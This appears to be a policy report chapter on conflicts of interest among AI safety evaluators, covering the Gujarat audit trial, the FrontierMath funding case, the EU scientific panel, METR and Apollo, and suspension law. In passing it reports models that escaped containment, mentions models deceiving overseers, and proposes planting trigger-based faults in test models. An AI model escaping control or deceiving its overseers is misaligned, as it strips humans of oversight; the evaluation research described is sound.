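Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, as AI developers usually do. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the trial, all in or around two large cities, to the new system, and the rest continued as before.

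The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The fee ranged from about $700 for the least accurate quarter to about $1,050 for the most accurate half.

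Under the old system, auditors mostly reported what the plants wanted the regulator to hear. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. Re-checks found that 59% of the readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Plants paid around $480 for an audit, less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

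The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The improvement did not come just from attracting better firms, because firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied. Some false reporting remained, however. For dust, 39% of auditors' readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants with the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so they had the most to fear from an honest audit. Accurate reports would probably have had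 less effect if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

We cannot tell from the trial which of the four parts caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor who faced re-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If a pool paid a generous fee but nobody re-checked the readings, the auditor could keep the money and report whatever the plant liked. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

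There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. But the researchers introduced this bonus for everyone in the new system at once, so something else at the same time could explain the jump. They also found tentative signs that, after a re-check at one client, auditors reported more accurately at their other clients under the old system.

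The old system had safeguards that appear in proposals for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports. False reporting was still widespread, probably because the regulator seldom checked the auditors' work.

Everyone also knew that the plants paid the auditors. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator already knew this and barely used them. In a sense, this is how disclosure is meant to work, since the reader knew about the tie and discounted the report. But the regulator still had no accurate readings, because even perfectly discounting a biased report can't recover information that the evaluator never collected.

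Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if auditors began to collude with the people re-checking them.

### Bias that evaluators do not notice

Much of the misreporting in Gujarat must have been deliberate, because auditors know when they are reporting measurements they never took. Other bias may be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. According to Cain, most people think of conflicts of interest as a problem of corruption, but considerable research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional.

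Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this kind of error. Cain describes a study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale in which professional estate agents valued a house. Changing the listing price strongly affected their valuations, which should depend on things like the house's size and condition. The agents had no conflict of interest, so the study shows only that irrelevant information can sway a professional's judgement.

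The coin and house experiments tested more directly whether a conflict distorts what advisers believe, because conflicted advisers also gave private estimates that earned them a bonus for accuracy. If it did, these estimates should have been too high. In the coin experiment they were about $1.20 to $1.30 higher than those of advisers with no conflict, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in the house experiment there was hardly any difference. This is only weak evidence that the advisers had fooled themselves. But they were students with a few dollars at stake, so the result may not apply to an evaluator who has spent six months in a developer's office.

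Teams may not correct the problem. Cain reviews research in which groups cooperated less with outsiders than individuals did, and suspects that groups of advisers may therefore give more self-interested advice. Cain did not test this, and a test would be useful because teams do most AI evaluations.

If bias is often unconscious, it is better to ask evaluators about facts they can check, such as whether they own shares in the developer or have discussed a job there, than to ask whether they feel biased. Similarly, penalties can punish an evaluator for hiding shares, but they can't stop the shares from influencing someone who honestly believes they have no effect.

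### What carries over to AI evaluation

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether financial or personal ties bias the people who evaluate AI. The closest studies are about using AI models to grade other models' answers, a method evaluators often use to save time.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI systems play down controversies about their own makers, also tested whether the models used as judges favoured their own companies. It found no significant favouritism for any of the seven companies tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Play Favorites* (2025) presents a method for measuring this kind of bias by comparing a model's ratings with human ones. The method can fail if the model has other preferences that humans don't share. For example, a grader may inflate the scores of its own answers but seem impartial because those answers are short and it favours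 long ones. Neither study helps much with human evaluators, because AI graders have no shares or job prospects to influence them.

The two explanations for advisers' exaggeration do not apply equally well to AI evaluators. The advisers in the coin and house studies made money by moving one listener's guess, so they had reason to exaggerate more when the listener had been warned about their conflict of interest. An evaluator who wants to please a developer has less reason to do this, because the developer can see what the report says. Moral licensing seems more likely. A team that has openly disclosed its free credits and friendships might worry less about giving the developer the benefit of the doubt.

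Readers of AI evaluations also vary more than the listeners in the experiments. Officials who read many reports may learn which ties matter, and rival evaluators may already know, but a journalist or a voter is in much the same position as the students with the coin jars. If a report said that two of nine team members used to work for the developer, most readers would not know whether to trust it 5% less or 50% less.

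Expert readers can make better use of a disclosure if someone asks them specific questions about it. RAND, a research institute, did this for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors had interests in the field. It gave the reviewers the full list of conflicts in advance, then asked whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could systematically favour the authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers also had to disclose their own ties. An authority could easily do the same for evaluations it commissions, although RAND's example shows only that the procedure is practical, not that it removes bias.

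The difference between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts is probably the most useful finding for AI evaluation. An evaluator who knows in advance that readers will learn about her ties may sell shares, turn down consulting work or postpone job talks to avoid embarrassment. But she can't undo a job she held last year, and she is unlikely to end a marriage because she has to declare it. Disclosure doesn't deter ties like these, and the coin and house experiments suggest that it could even make the bias a little worse.

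Dependence on a developer for access is mostly an unavoidable tie, because an evaluator that needs the developer's permission can end that dependence only by giving up the work.

Elena, the hypothetical evaluator who left the developer nine months ago, has both kinds of tie. Her husband could sell his shares and she could stop using the developer's free credits, but she can't change the fact that she used to work there. Someone would have to manage that tie another way, for instance by keeping her off the parts of the assessment that concern her former team.

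A disclosure requirement can discourage evaluators from taking on conflicts of interest only if they know about it beforehand. Auditors in Illinois will know from the start that they must list their conflicts, so the state's law could discourage some conflicts.

A narrow disclosure rule can also encourage people to work around it. According to Cain, advisers may try to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even when this is costly. If a rule covers only the previous 12 months, for example, a consultant might wait until the thirteenth month to join an evaluation, with loyalties unchanged. A general clause like the EU's would make this harder.

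The Gujarat trial supports taking the choice and payment of evaluators away from developers, as supporters of a pooled fund propose, but only in combination with fixed fees and re-checks. Some AI evaluations are also hard to re-check. A second team can easily give a model the same 500 biology questions, but it is much harder to repeat months of interviews and reading inside a company, where two honest teams could reach different conclusions. Paying for accuracy in that case could reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checks them.

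Duflo and colleagues suggest adapting the system when auditors need time to learn about a client. Regulators could then assign an auditor for several years instead of one. This would suit AI evaluators who need to understand a developer's internal tools, but it would also give them more time to become friends with the developer's staff.

### A trial for AI evaluators

The Gujarat trial divided hundreds of plants into two groups, but AI has only a handful of leading developers, so the same design would not work. A trial could instead assign evaluators at random. The biggest difficulty would be checking their findings, since nobody has an independent measure of how safe a commercial model is. The organisers could avoid this by training models to have known faults, such as giving dangerous chemistry advice whenever a user claims to be a teacher. They should include some models without planted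 faults, to catch evaluators who raise false alarms.

Each evaluator would assess several of these models. One assessment would earn a flat fee from a neutral fund. In the others, the evaluator would have a real conflict, because the developer (or researchers playing that part) would choose whom to rehire for a well-paid second round. These conflicted assessments would differ in two ways, giving four combinations:

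| | Report does not mention the conflict | Report states the conflict on its first page |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator must accept the conflict | Tests the effect of a hidden tie | Tests whether disclosure backfires |
| Evaluator can take a smaller flat fee instead | Shows how many accept a tie in private | Tests whether disclosure makes people refuse it |

The main result would be the share of planted faults that evaluators missed under each arrangement. The researchers should count everyone who could refuse the conflict, including those who kept it. Otherwise they might compare unusually scrupulous people with everyone else and wrongly attribute the difference to disclosure.

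If evaluators miss 20% of faults without a conflict and 30% with one, the trial would need about 290 assessments under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 290 people if each evaluator did one assessment under each of the five arrangements. Only a few hundred specialists do such work full time, so the trial would probably have to include academics and consultants. Comparing each evaluator's results across arrangements could somewhat reduce the number of people needed.

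Evaluators who go through five arrangements in a week will guess what the trial is about and behave well. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skill by mixing simulated cases into their routine work, so that they don't know which cases are tests. The same method could work here if evaluators agreed beforehand that some of their assignments over the following year would be part of a study.

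The organisers could then use the finished reports to test readers. They would give each report to officials and journalists, with the conflict-of-interest statement in only some copies, and ask them how likely the model is to have a serious fault. Because the organisers know whether it has one, they could measure whether the statement makes readers' estimates more accurate or just makes them distrust every report.

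*Frontier AI Auditing* asks AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, and they might also fund a trial like this. Funding from the companies would be awkward, since the trial might show that evaluators go easy on them.

Researchers can't randomly assign marriages or old friendships, but they could compare how many planted faults evaluators with and without such ties find in the same models. Former employees of a developer might miss more faults out of loyalty, or find more because they know where to look.

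## Should perceived conflicts count when few experts are available?

Evaluators should probably have to declare ties that merely look bad, but excluding them for such ties is harder to justify when only a few hundred people do this work full time. Outsiders can learn that an evaluator has a close friend at the developer, but not whether the friendship changed a finding, and the evaluator may not know either. Such ties matter even if the report is accurate, because it does little good when regulators and voters don't believe it.

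Most people who know the newest AI systems well have some tie that could look bad. A rule that excluded all of them might leave the testing to people with no such ties but little relevant experience. It could also help a developer remove an evaluator it dislikes, since alleging an appearance of bias is much easier than proving actual bias.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The main AI case of a hidden tie concerns FrontierMath, a maths test launched in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians created the problems. Epoch kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that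 its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%.

That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors pointed this out in a post on the forum LessWrong called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not even to email about the problems. The contractor thought most of them had therefore assumed nobody outside Epoch would see the answers.

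According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore check its own models against the problems whenever it liked.

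The contract also let OpenAI decide when Epoch could publicly disclose the company's role. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch, but received it only around the time of the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them, not systematically, and did not name OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the contractor's post and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

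Some of the mathematicians felt misled. Carina Hong, then a PhD student at Stanford, wrote on X that six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access. Commenters on the LessWrong post thought some contributors had joined to help the world notice dangerous capabilities and had unknowingly given OpenAI a tool for improving its models.

There is much less evidence that the tie affected o3's score. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed the 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. The verbal agreement also didn't rule out using the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would tend to raise the chosen model's score.

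In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. This isn't evidence of cheating either, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI announced in December, OpenAI had used a lot of computing power for its own test, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

The 50 held-back problems are a useful but weak safeguard. If they were selected at random and a model solves 25% of the 250 problems OpenAI has seen, its score on the other 50 could easily be up to 13 percentage points higher or lower by chance alone. Comparing the two scores would reveal a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could miss a modest advantage.

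Developer funding doesn't have to cause a scandal. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected only to the concealment, not to the money or OpenAI's access. If Epoch had announced the funding and access in November, some mathematicians would have declined to contribute, and readers could have interpreted OpenAI's 25% score accordingly. A duty to declare ties would therefore be much more useful if it also barred evaluators from signing contracts that let a developer delay the declaration.

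Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish both. It has also disclosed that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. As a simple check on any evaluator, another commenter suggested asking whether it has an undisclosed funder and accepting "yes", "no" or "can't reply". An evaluator bound by a secrecy clause could honestly answer "can't reply", which would be enough of a warning.

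### The EU's scientific panel

FrontierMath involved a large contract that most people would want to know about. The European Commission faced harder cases when it chose the 60 experts for its scientific panel, because many candidates had weaker or older ties.

In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, urged officials to avoid any appearance of a conflict. ICCL argued that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission should exclude conflicts because it could not hope to manage them.

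ICCL also made a legal argument. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a drug company whose product the Commission had refused to approve. The court found that the process for choosing expert advisers had not ruled out legitimate doubts about their impartiality. The company did not have to prove that any adviser was actually biased. An AI developer could use the same argument against a decision that relied on the panel.

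ICCL thought the Commission would easily find enough experts without conflicts, since the EU and its member states fund excellent academics. But its letter also quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the top US antitrust official, who complained that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare. If the same is true of AI experts, excluding everyone with an apparent conflict would rule out many of them. ICCL's fallback was to put experts with conflicts on the advisory forum, a separate body that includes industry.

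Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, took nearly the opposite view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He argued that the best people often have some contact with industry, such as research grants or contracts to test models. He considered this acceptable if a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. He also thought the panel needed people from independent evaluation organisations, because they had experience finding out what the models could do.

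The European Commission announced its choice of members in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest in one document. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had asked in its *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* for declarations to be published within two weeks, but the final rule only requires the Commission to avoid undue delay.

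Most members work in academia, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. But the Commission did not exclude everyone with a link to industry. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which charges developers for evaluations. Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks. That gives him no obvious reason to favour a developer, but a developer might perceive a conflict in the other direction.

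Hobbhahn's position shows how difficult the question is. He serves on the panel in a personal capacity, and the contracts with developers belong to Apollo. Few people know more about models that deceive their overseers, one of the risks the panel is meant to warn about. Yet many outsiders would see a possible conflict if the panel discussed one of Apollo's clients, however carefully he behaved.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported in November 2026 that the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. Apollo signed an evaluation agreement with OpenAI the same month. The Commission's report doesn't mention whether any members recused themselves from the questions to particular companies. Publishing a list of recusals for each task would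 settle that doubt with almost no effort.

The panel's rules, read literally, might even exclude Hobbhahn. Members may not work for any provider of AI systems, and Apollo is building a product that monitors AI agents. If that product counts as an AI system, Apollo may be a provider. The Commission appointed him anyway, so it presumably interprets the rule or the product more narrowly. Publishing its reasoning would help future applicants who work for evaluators that also sell products.

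A public dispute in early June 2026 concerned the ties of an EU adviser, not an evaluator. The European Commission had appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. bluewin's *New EU AI advisor* reports that Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected because Siemens had lobbied to exempt industry from the stricter parts of the AI Act and its results depended heavily on the expansion of data centres. About 40 members of the Parliament asked the Commission how it would prevent a conflict of interest, according to Dagens PS's *Kritik mot danskt AI-sändebud i EU*.

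The Commission replied that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027, as Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported. But a spokesperson declined to describe its other safeguards in detail, citing data protection. This was a poor way to handle a perceived conflict. Even if the safeguards are excellent, critics can't judge them, so the appearance of a conflict remains.

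### How METR and Apollo Research describe their ties

The leading evaluators publish quite a lot about their own funding. Their pages show that avoiding one type of tie often means accepting another.

METR refuses money from AI companies, but people could still see conflicts of interest in its other funding. It names many of its donors, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought shares in Anthropic in 2024. A sceptic could argue that the Jane Street donors would like Anthropic to do well. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, so a developer facing an EU investigation could argue that METR works for the investigators.

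METR's free use of models is a more direct link to the companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that several companies provide it even when METR isn't conducting a specific evaluation. In most professions, such free access would be at least a perceived conflict. Barnes was appealing for donations at the time and presented independence as a reason to give. METR could pay for some of its tokens with donations, but only the companies can provide access to their unreleased models.

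METR commits to disclosing, in its reports on companies, any conflicts it can't mitigate. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its six levels of confidentiality, which range from public to restricted even inside METR, also apply to information about funding and relationships with AI companies. An evaluator has to protect some of this information, such as the date of an unreleased model, but the same system could conceal a tie that readers should know about, as the FrontierMath contract did. METR could reassure readers by specifying which facts about funding it will never keep confidential.

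Apollo Research has changed more than METR. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors including the venture capital firm 50Y, and set up a product team to build tools that monitor AI agents. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who became a prominent critic of OpenAI.

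The product could create a conflict that Apollo Research's published norms don't cover. Apollo plans to offer it first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. Apollo refuses grants and investments from those developers outside its evaluation contracts, but a software subscription is neither a grant nor an investment. The norms were published two months before Apollo announced the product team. Apollo's four published rules on conflicts also don't cover former jobs, so they wouldn't require a researcher who left a developer last month and kept no shares to step aside.

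It is hard to call either Apollo or METR free of perceived conflicts. Apollo's income from developers is a conventional conflict, though the developers are paying for a service. METR is impressively independent of developers' money, but it relies on their goodwill for models and tokens. A rule excluding evaluators with any apparent dependence on developers would probably exclude both.

### How developers could exploit the rules

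The Court of Justice case shows that a company can overturn an unfavourable decision by pointing to the appearance of bias. This protects companies from genuinely unfair experts, and a developer should be able to object if its evaluator also works for its main rival. But developers may look for conflicts of interest among their critics and overlook those of evaluators who favour them.

Kokotajlo's role at Apollo is a good example. Someone worried about leniency might object that he used to work at OpenAI, while OpenAI might object that he left and criticised it. A test broad enough to count both objections would find a conflict for almost anyone who had worked at a developer, whether they left on good or bad terms.

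A developer could even create the tie itself by offering a well-paid job to an evaluator who is about to criticise its model. If any job offer counts as a perceived conflict, the developer can remove her from the assessment this way. METR's test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the facts would trust the work materially less. Under that test, an offer that she immediately refused and reported should not matter.

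Developers should have to raise objections to an evaluator before the work starts, or within a few days of learning about a tie, so that they can't hold one back until they see the results. They should have to identify a fact, such as a contract or a shareholding, instead of alleging general hostility. Someone other than the developer should decide on each objection and publish it with the decision, so that readers can see if a developer objects only to evaluators who have previously criticised it.

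### Tests for perceived conflicts

The reasonable-observer test is the most flexible because it can catch unusual arrangements, such as the FrontierMath contract, without anyone having to predict them. The EU uses a version of it for declarations, and METR uses a narrower one for its own staff. But reasonable people disagree. In the discussion of the contractor's post, one commenter thought OpenAI's special access was a big deal and the undisclosed funding relatively minor, while another objected only to the secrecy, not to the access or the funding. An evaluator who doesn't know which view a regulator will take cannot be sure of complying.

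A list of named ties is much more predictable. It might cover jobs within a certain period, shares held by anyone in the household, and payments from developers. Evaluators can check it in ten minutes, and an authority can check their answers. But people who write lists think of familiar problems and can miss unfamiliar ones. A typical list would have caught OpenAI's payment to Epoch, but probably not that OpenAI had the answers to Epoch's benchmark, which worried many people more.

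Minimum thresholds exclude interests that most people would accept are harmless, such as $200 of shares in a pension. American federal ethics rules, for example, have long let officials work on matters involving a listed company if they own no more than $15,000 of its shares. But thresholds don't work for friendships or talks about a job, and they are difficult to apply to shares in private companies, which are hard to value. An evaluator also shouldn't be able to ignore a small stake in a start-up that could be worth a hundred times as much in three years.

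The table applies these tests to Elena, the hypothetical evaluator who left the developer's safety team nine months ago, and to the FrontierMath contract. It assumes a list with a 12-month limit on past jobs and a $15,000 threshold.

| Test | Elena's old job | Her husband's shares | Her free credits | OpenAI's FrontierMath contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable observer, as METR defines it | Counts | Count unless trivial | Depends on the amount | Counts |
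| List of named ties | Counts | Count | Count only if the list includes gifts in kind | Payment counts; access to the answers probably doesn't |
| Money threshold alone | No answer | Count above $15,000 | Count above $15,000 | Payment almost certainly counts |

The tests work best together. A list can name the ties evaluators must always declare, with a threshold for small financial interests, and a reasonable-observer clause can cover whatever the list misses. Because that clause is vague, an honest mistake in applying it should lead to a correction. The authority could reserve severe penalties for a false answer to a specific question on the list.

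None of these tests determines what should happen after an evaluator declares a conflict. Recusal is often better than exclusion, especially in a large group. The EU's panel has 60 members, so it can easily spare three when it discusses a particular developer. A firm of eight can't spare people as easily, and individual recusal doesn't help when the tie belongs to the whole firm, as with Apollo's contracts. The firm would then have to publish the tie and let another organisation check its main findings, or turn the work down.

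Who decides on recusal also matters. Epoch's staff probably acted in good faith when they chose which mathematicians to inform, but they got it wrong. An evaluator's colleague is likely to judge her conflicts almost as leniently as she would. A small outside committee could decide the difficult cases for several organisations and publish short anonymous summaries, from which evaluators would gradually learn what a reasonable observer considers a conflict.

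### How many experts are there?

Nobody has published figures that would settle how large the expert pool is, though people on both sides make confident claims about it. A rough calculation suggests that headcount may not be the main problem. Six METR employees received employee-level access at Anthropic. If each of the six companies that signed the White House pledge on outside auditing hosted a team of that size, they would need 36 people in total. Even if a strict rule excluded three-quarters of 300 specialists, 75 would remain.

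But those 75 might include forty people who are good at hacking tests and two who understand biological weapons. Some would be unavailable because they work for governments, and others would not want to move. The relevant figure is the number of qualified, available people in each speciality, broken down by the type, size and age of their ties. It would also help to know how many would sell their shares or give up consulting if a rule required it, since the rule would not exclude them.

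The European Commission may already have the best data on how many qualified experts have ties to developers. Hundreds of people applied for the panel, as Zenner reports, and each had to submit a declaration of interests. Without naming anyone, the Commission could publish how many qualified applicants had no ties to a developer, how many had only old or small ones, and how many it rejected because of a tie. The figures would be imperfect because people who expected to fail the independence test may not have applied, and because at least 48 of the 60 places had to go to experts from the EU or the four European Free Trade Association countries. Judging by the published nationalities, ten members come from elsewhere.

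Counting today's specialists could also make the shortage look more permanent than it is. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that researchers who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing and model access they needed, never achieved more than partial independence. Some capable people with no ties to developers are missing from the pool of evaluators because they can't access the models. If authorities gave them access and computing power, the pool would grow without any change to the conflict rules.

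Authorities also need to know how much excluding people with ties would lower the quality of evaluations. A trial could measure this by comparing how many planted faults former employees and complete outsiders find. If the outsiders found nearly as many, and every speciality still had several times as many people as it needed, an authority could reasonably exclude anyone with a serious apparent conflict. If only two biologists were left, it would do better to let a third with an old tie take part, publish the tie and have someone else check the results.

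## Should suspension come before a hearing?

An authority with documents showing that an evaluator hid a serious conflict of interest should usually be able to suspend her first and hear her side within days. American law permits this, although no AI rule yet makes such a suspension automatic. EU law normally requires the authority to hear her first, but giving her a day or two to reply in writing may be enough. Immediate suspension is much harder to justify if the omission looks accidental or nobody else can finish the work.

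### The case for suspending at once

Suppose an authority asked Elena, the hypothetical evaluator, about her household's shares and she answered "none", although her husband owns shares in the developer. The authority finds out on the third day of a ten-day evaluation. If she carries on until a hearing, she will keep choosing which tests to run and which odd results to follow up. Removing her name from the report afterwards would not undo those choices, so the authority may have to pay for the whole evaluation again.

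She may also have access to valuable secrets. Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation, the Commission can demand every level of access that a developer's own employees have, including source code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. This sensibly prevents the developer from watching the tests, but the developer might then not notice if an evaluator with a hidden tie to a competitor copied something, so the Commission would need its own logs.

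Delay favours evaluators who deliberately hid a conflict of interest. If Elena keeps her fee and her access until the hearing, she has a reason to ask for more time. She can also use that time to tamper with evidence, and the model may be on sale before anyone decides her case.

### The case for waiting

Authorities make mistakes. A match in a share register may refer to a different person with the same name, or to shares the evaluator sold before she signed her declaration. Even a real omission may be trivial. A consultant with forty past clients can easily forget one, and a rule that treats her as a liar will discourage careful people from doing the work.

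Automatic suspension would also give developers a way to stop a test. A developer that expects a harsh report could file a complaint the day before the report is due. If the complaint alone triggered a suspension, the developer would get the delay it wanted even if the complaint were false.

Sometimes no one else can do a suspended specialist's work, so important tests may never happen. The public could then be worse off than with a complete report that disclosed a few shares owned by the specialist's husband.

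### What American law allows

The usual American test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let officials stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Judges consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would help. They weigh these against the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure.

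In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a policeman whom a university had suspended without pay after his arrest on a felony charge. The university did not have to hear him first, mainly because the arrest and the charge already showed that it had reasonable grounds for the suspension.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is closer to an evaluator's situation because it concerned a licence. New York licensed harness-racing trainers. On 22 June 1976 a horse trained by John Barchi finished second, and a urine test then found a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. On 8 July an official nevertheless suspended him for 15 days from 10 July. State law entitled him to a hearing afterwards but set no date for it, and gave officials up to 30 days after the hearing to decide.

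The U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi before a hearing. The state needed only probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had at least been negligent. A testing official's statement was enough, even though nobody had yet challenged it. But after the suspension, the hearing had to start and finish "without appreciable delay". New York's procedure failed this requirement, since Barchi could easily have served his whole 15-day suspension before anyone heard his case.

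In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Barry v. Barchi*, four justices warned in a separate opinion that a temporary penalty can quickly become a final one. A suspended horse trainer loses income from races and is likely to lose clients gained over a career. An evaluation firm would face the same danger, since a developer might replace it during a two-week suspension and never come back.

For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of the positive drug test would be a document that contradicts her declaration, such as a share register or a payroll record. An anonymous email wouldn't be enough. New York also presumed that a trainer whose horse tested positive had either drugged it or failed to guard it, unless evidence showed otherwise, and the Court accepted this presumption for an interim suspension.

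An authority could similarly presume that an evaluator who answered a specific question wrongly was at least careless. She could then rebut this at the hearing. The presumption would be much less fair if the question was vague, such as whether she has any tie that someone might see as a conflict.

These constitutional protections apply only if the holder has a property interest in the licence. Barchi had one because New York could suspend him only if it showed certain facts. A Californian IVO would probably have one too if the state's procedures limit the grounds for suspension. The protections don't bind private companies, so a developer that cuts off an evaluator's access owes her only what their contract requires.

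Section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which the National Archives reproduces, also entitles federal licence holders to a warning and a chance to comply before suspension, unless their conduct was wilful or the public interest requires otherwise.

This law would cover the licences in the FRONTIER Act but not California's designations, because it binds only federal agencies. It suits undisclosed ties quite well, since an evaluator who forgot to list some shares could declare or sell them within days of a warning. However, to suspend an evaluator without warning because she lied, the agency has to decide that she lied before it has heard from her. The "public interest" exception is also so loosely worded that an agency in a hurry might rely on it every time.

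An agency can't avoid the procedure by ignoring a renewal application. If the holder applied on time, a licence for continuing work stays valid until the agency decides.

### What EU law allows

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an institution acts against them, so the Commission can't make it normal procedure to suspend evaluators first and hear them afterward.

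In its 2008 *Kadi* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that officials may freeze people's assets without warning them first, because a warning would let them move the money. The court still ruled against the freeze, partly because officials had not told those affected what the evidence was, even after the freeze.

A warning could similarly let an evaluator copy confidential files. But the Commission can usually prevent this by closing her account for two days while she replies, so it would struggle to justify skipping the hearing altogether. It could set a very short deadline, though, since the July 2026 regulation guarantees evaluators no minimum time to reply.

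The same regulation lets the Commission act urgently against developers. For example, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding, meaning the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach of the AI Act. The regulation gives it no comparable interim power over the experts who test the models.

### How other professions do it

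The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can ban accountants from practising before it. Practising includes preparing documents that companies file with the SEC. Its fastest suspensions rely on decisions already made by other bodies. Under the rule quoted by BrokeAndBroker, a legal blog, the SEC suspends an accountant "forthwith" if a state has suspended or revoked their licence or a court has convicted them of a felony.

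The SEC can also suspend an accountant temporarily, without a hearing, if it has sued them and obtained a permanent court order barring them from breaking securities law. The suspension becomes permanent unless the accountant asks the SEC to lift it within 30 days. Suspending these accountants before a hearing is fairer because they have normally had a chance to defend themselves in court.

Even so, a temporary suspension can last for months. The SEC's *Order Denying Petition to Lift Temporary Suspension and Directing Hearing* (2023) concerned Andy Chen, an accountant who had misled foreign investors about how a company he ran would use their money. A court issued an order against him in August 2022, and the SEC suspended him nearly three months later. He objected in December, and in January 2023 the SEC refused to lift the suspension and ordered a hearing.

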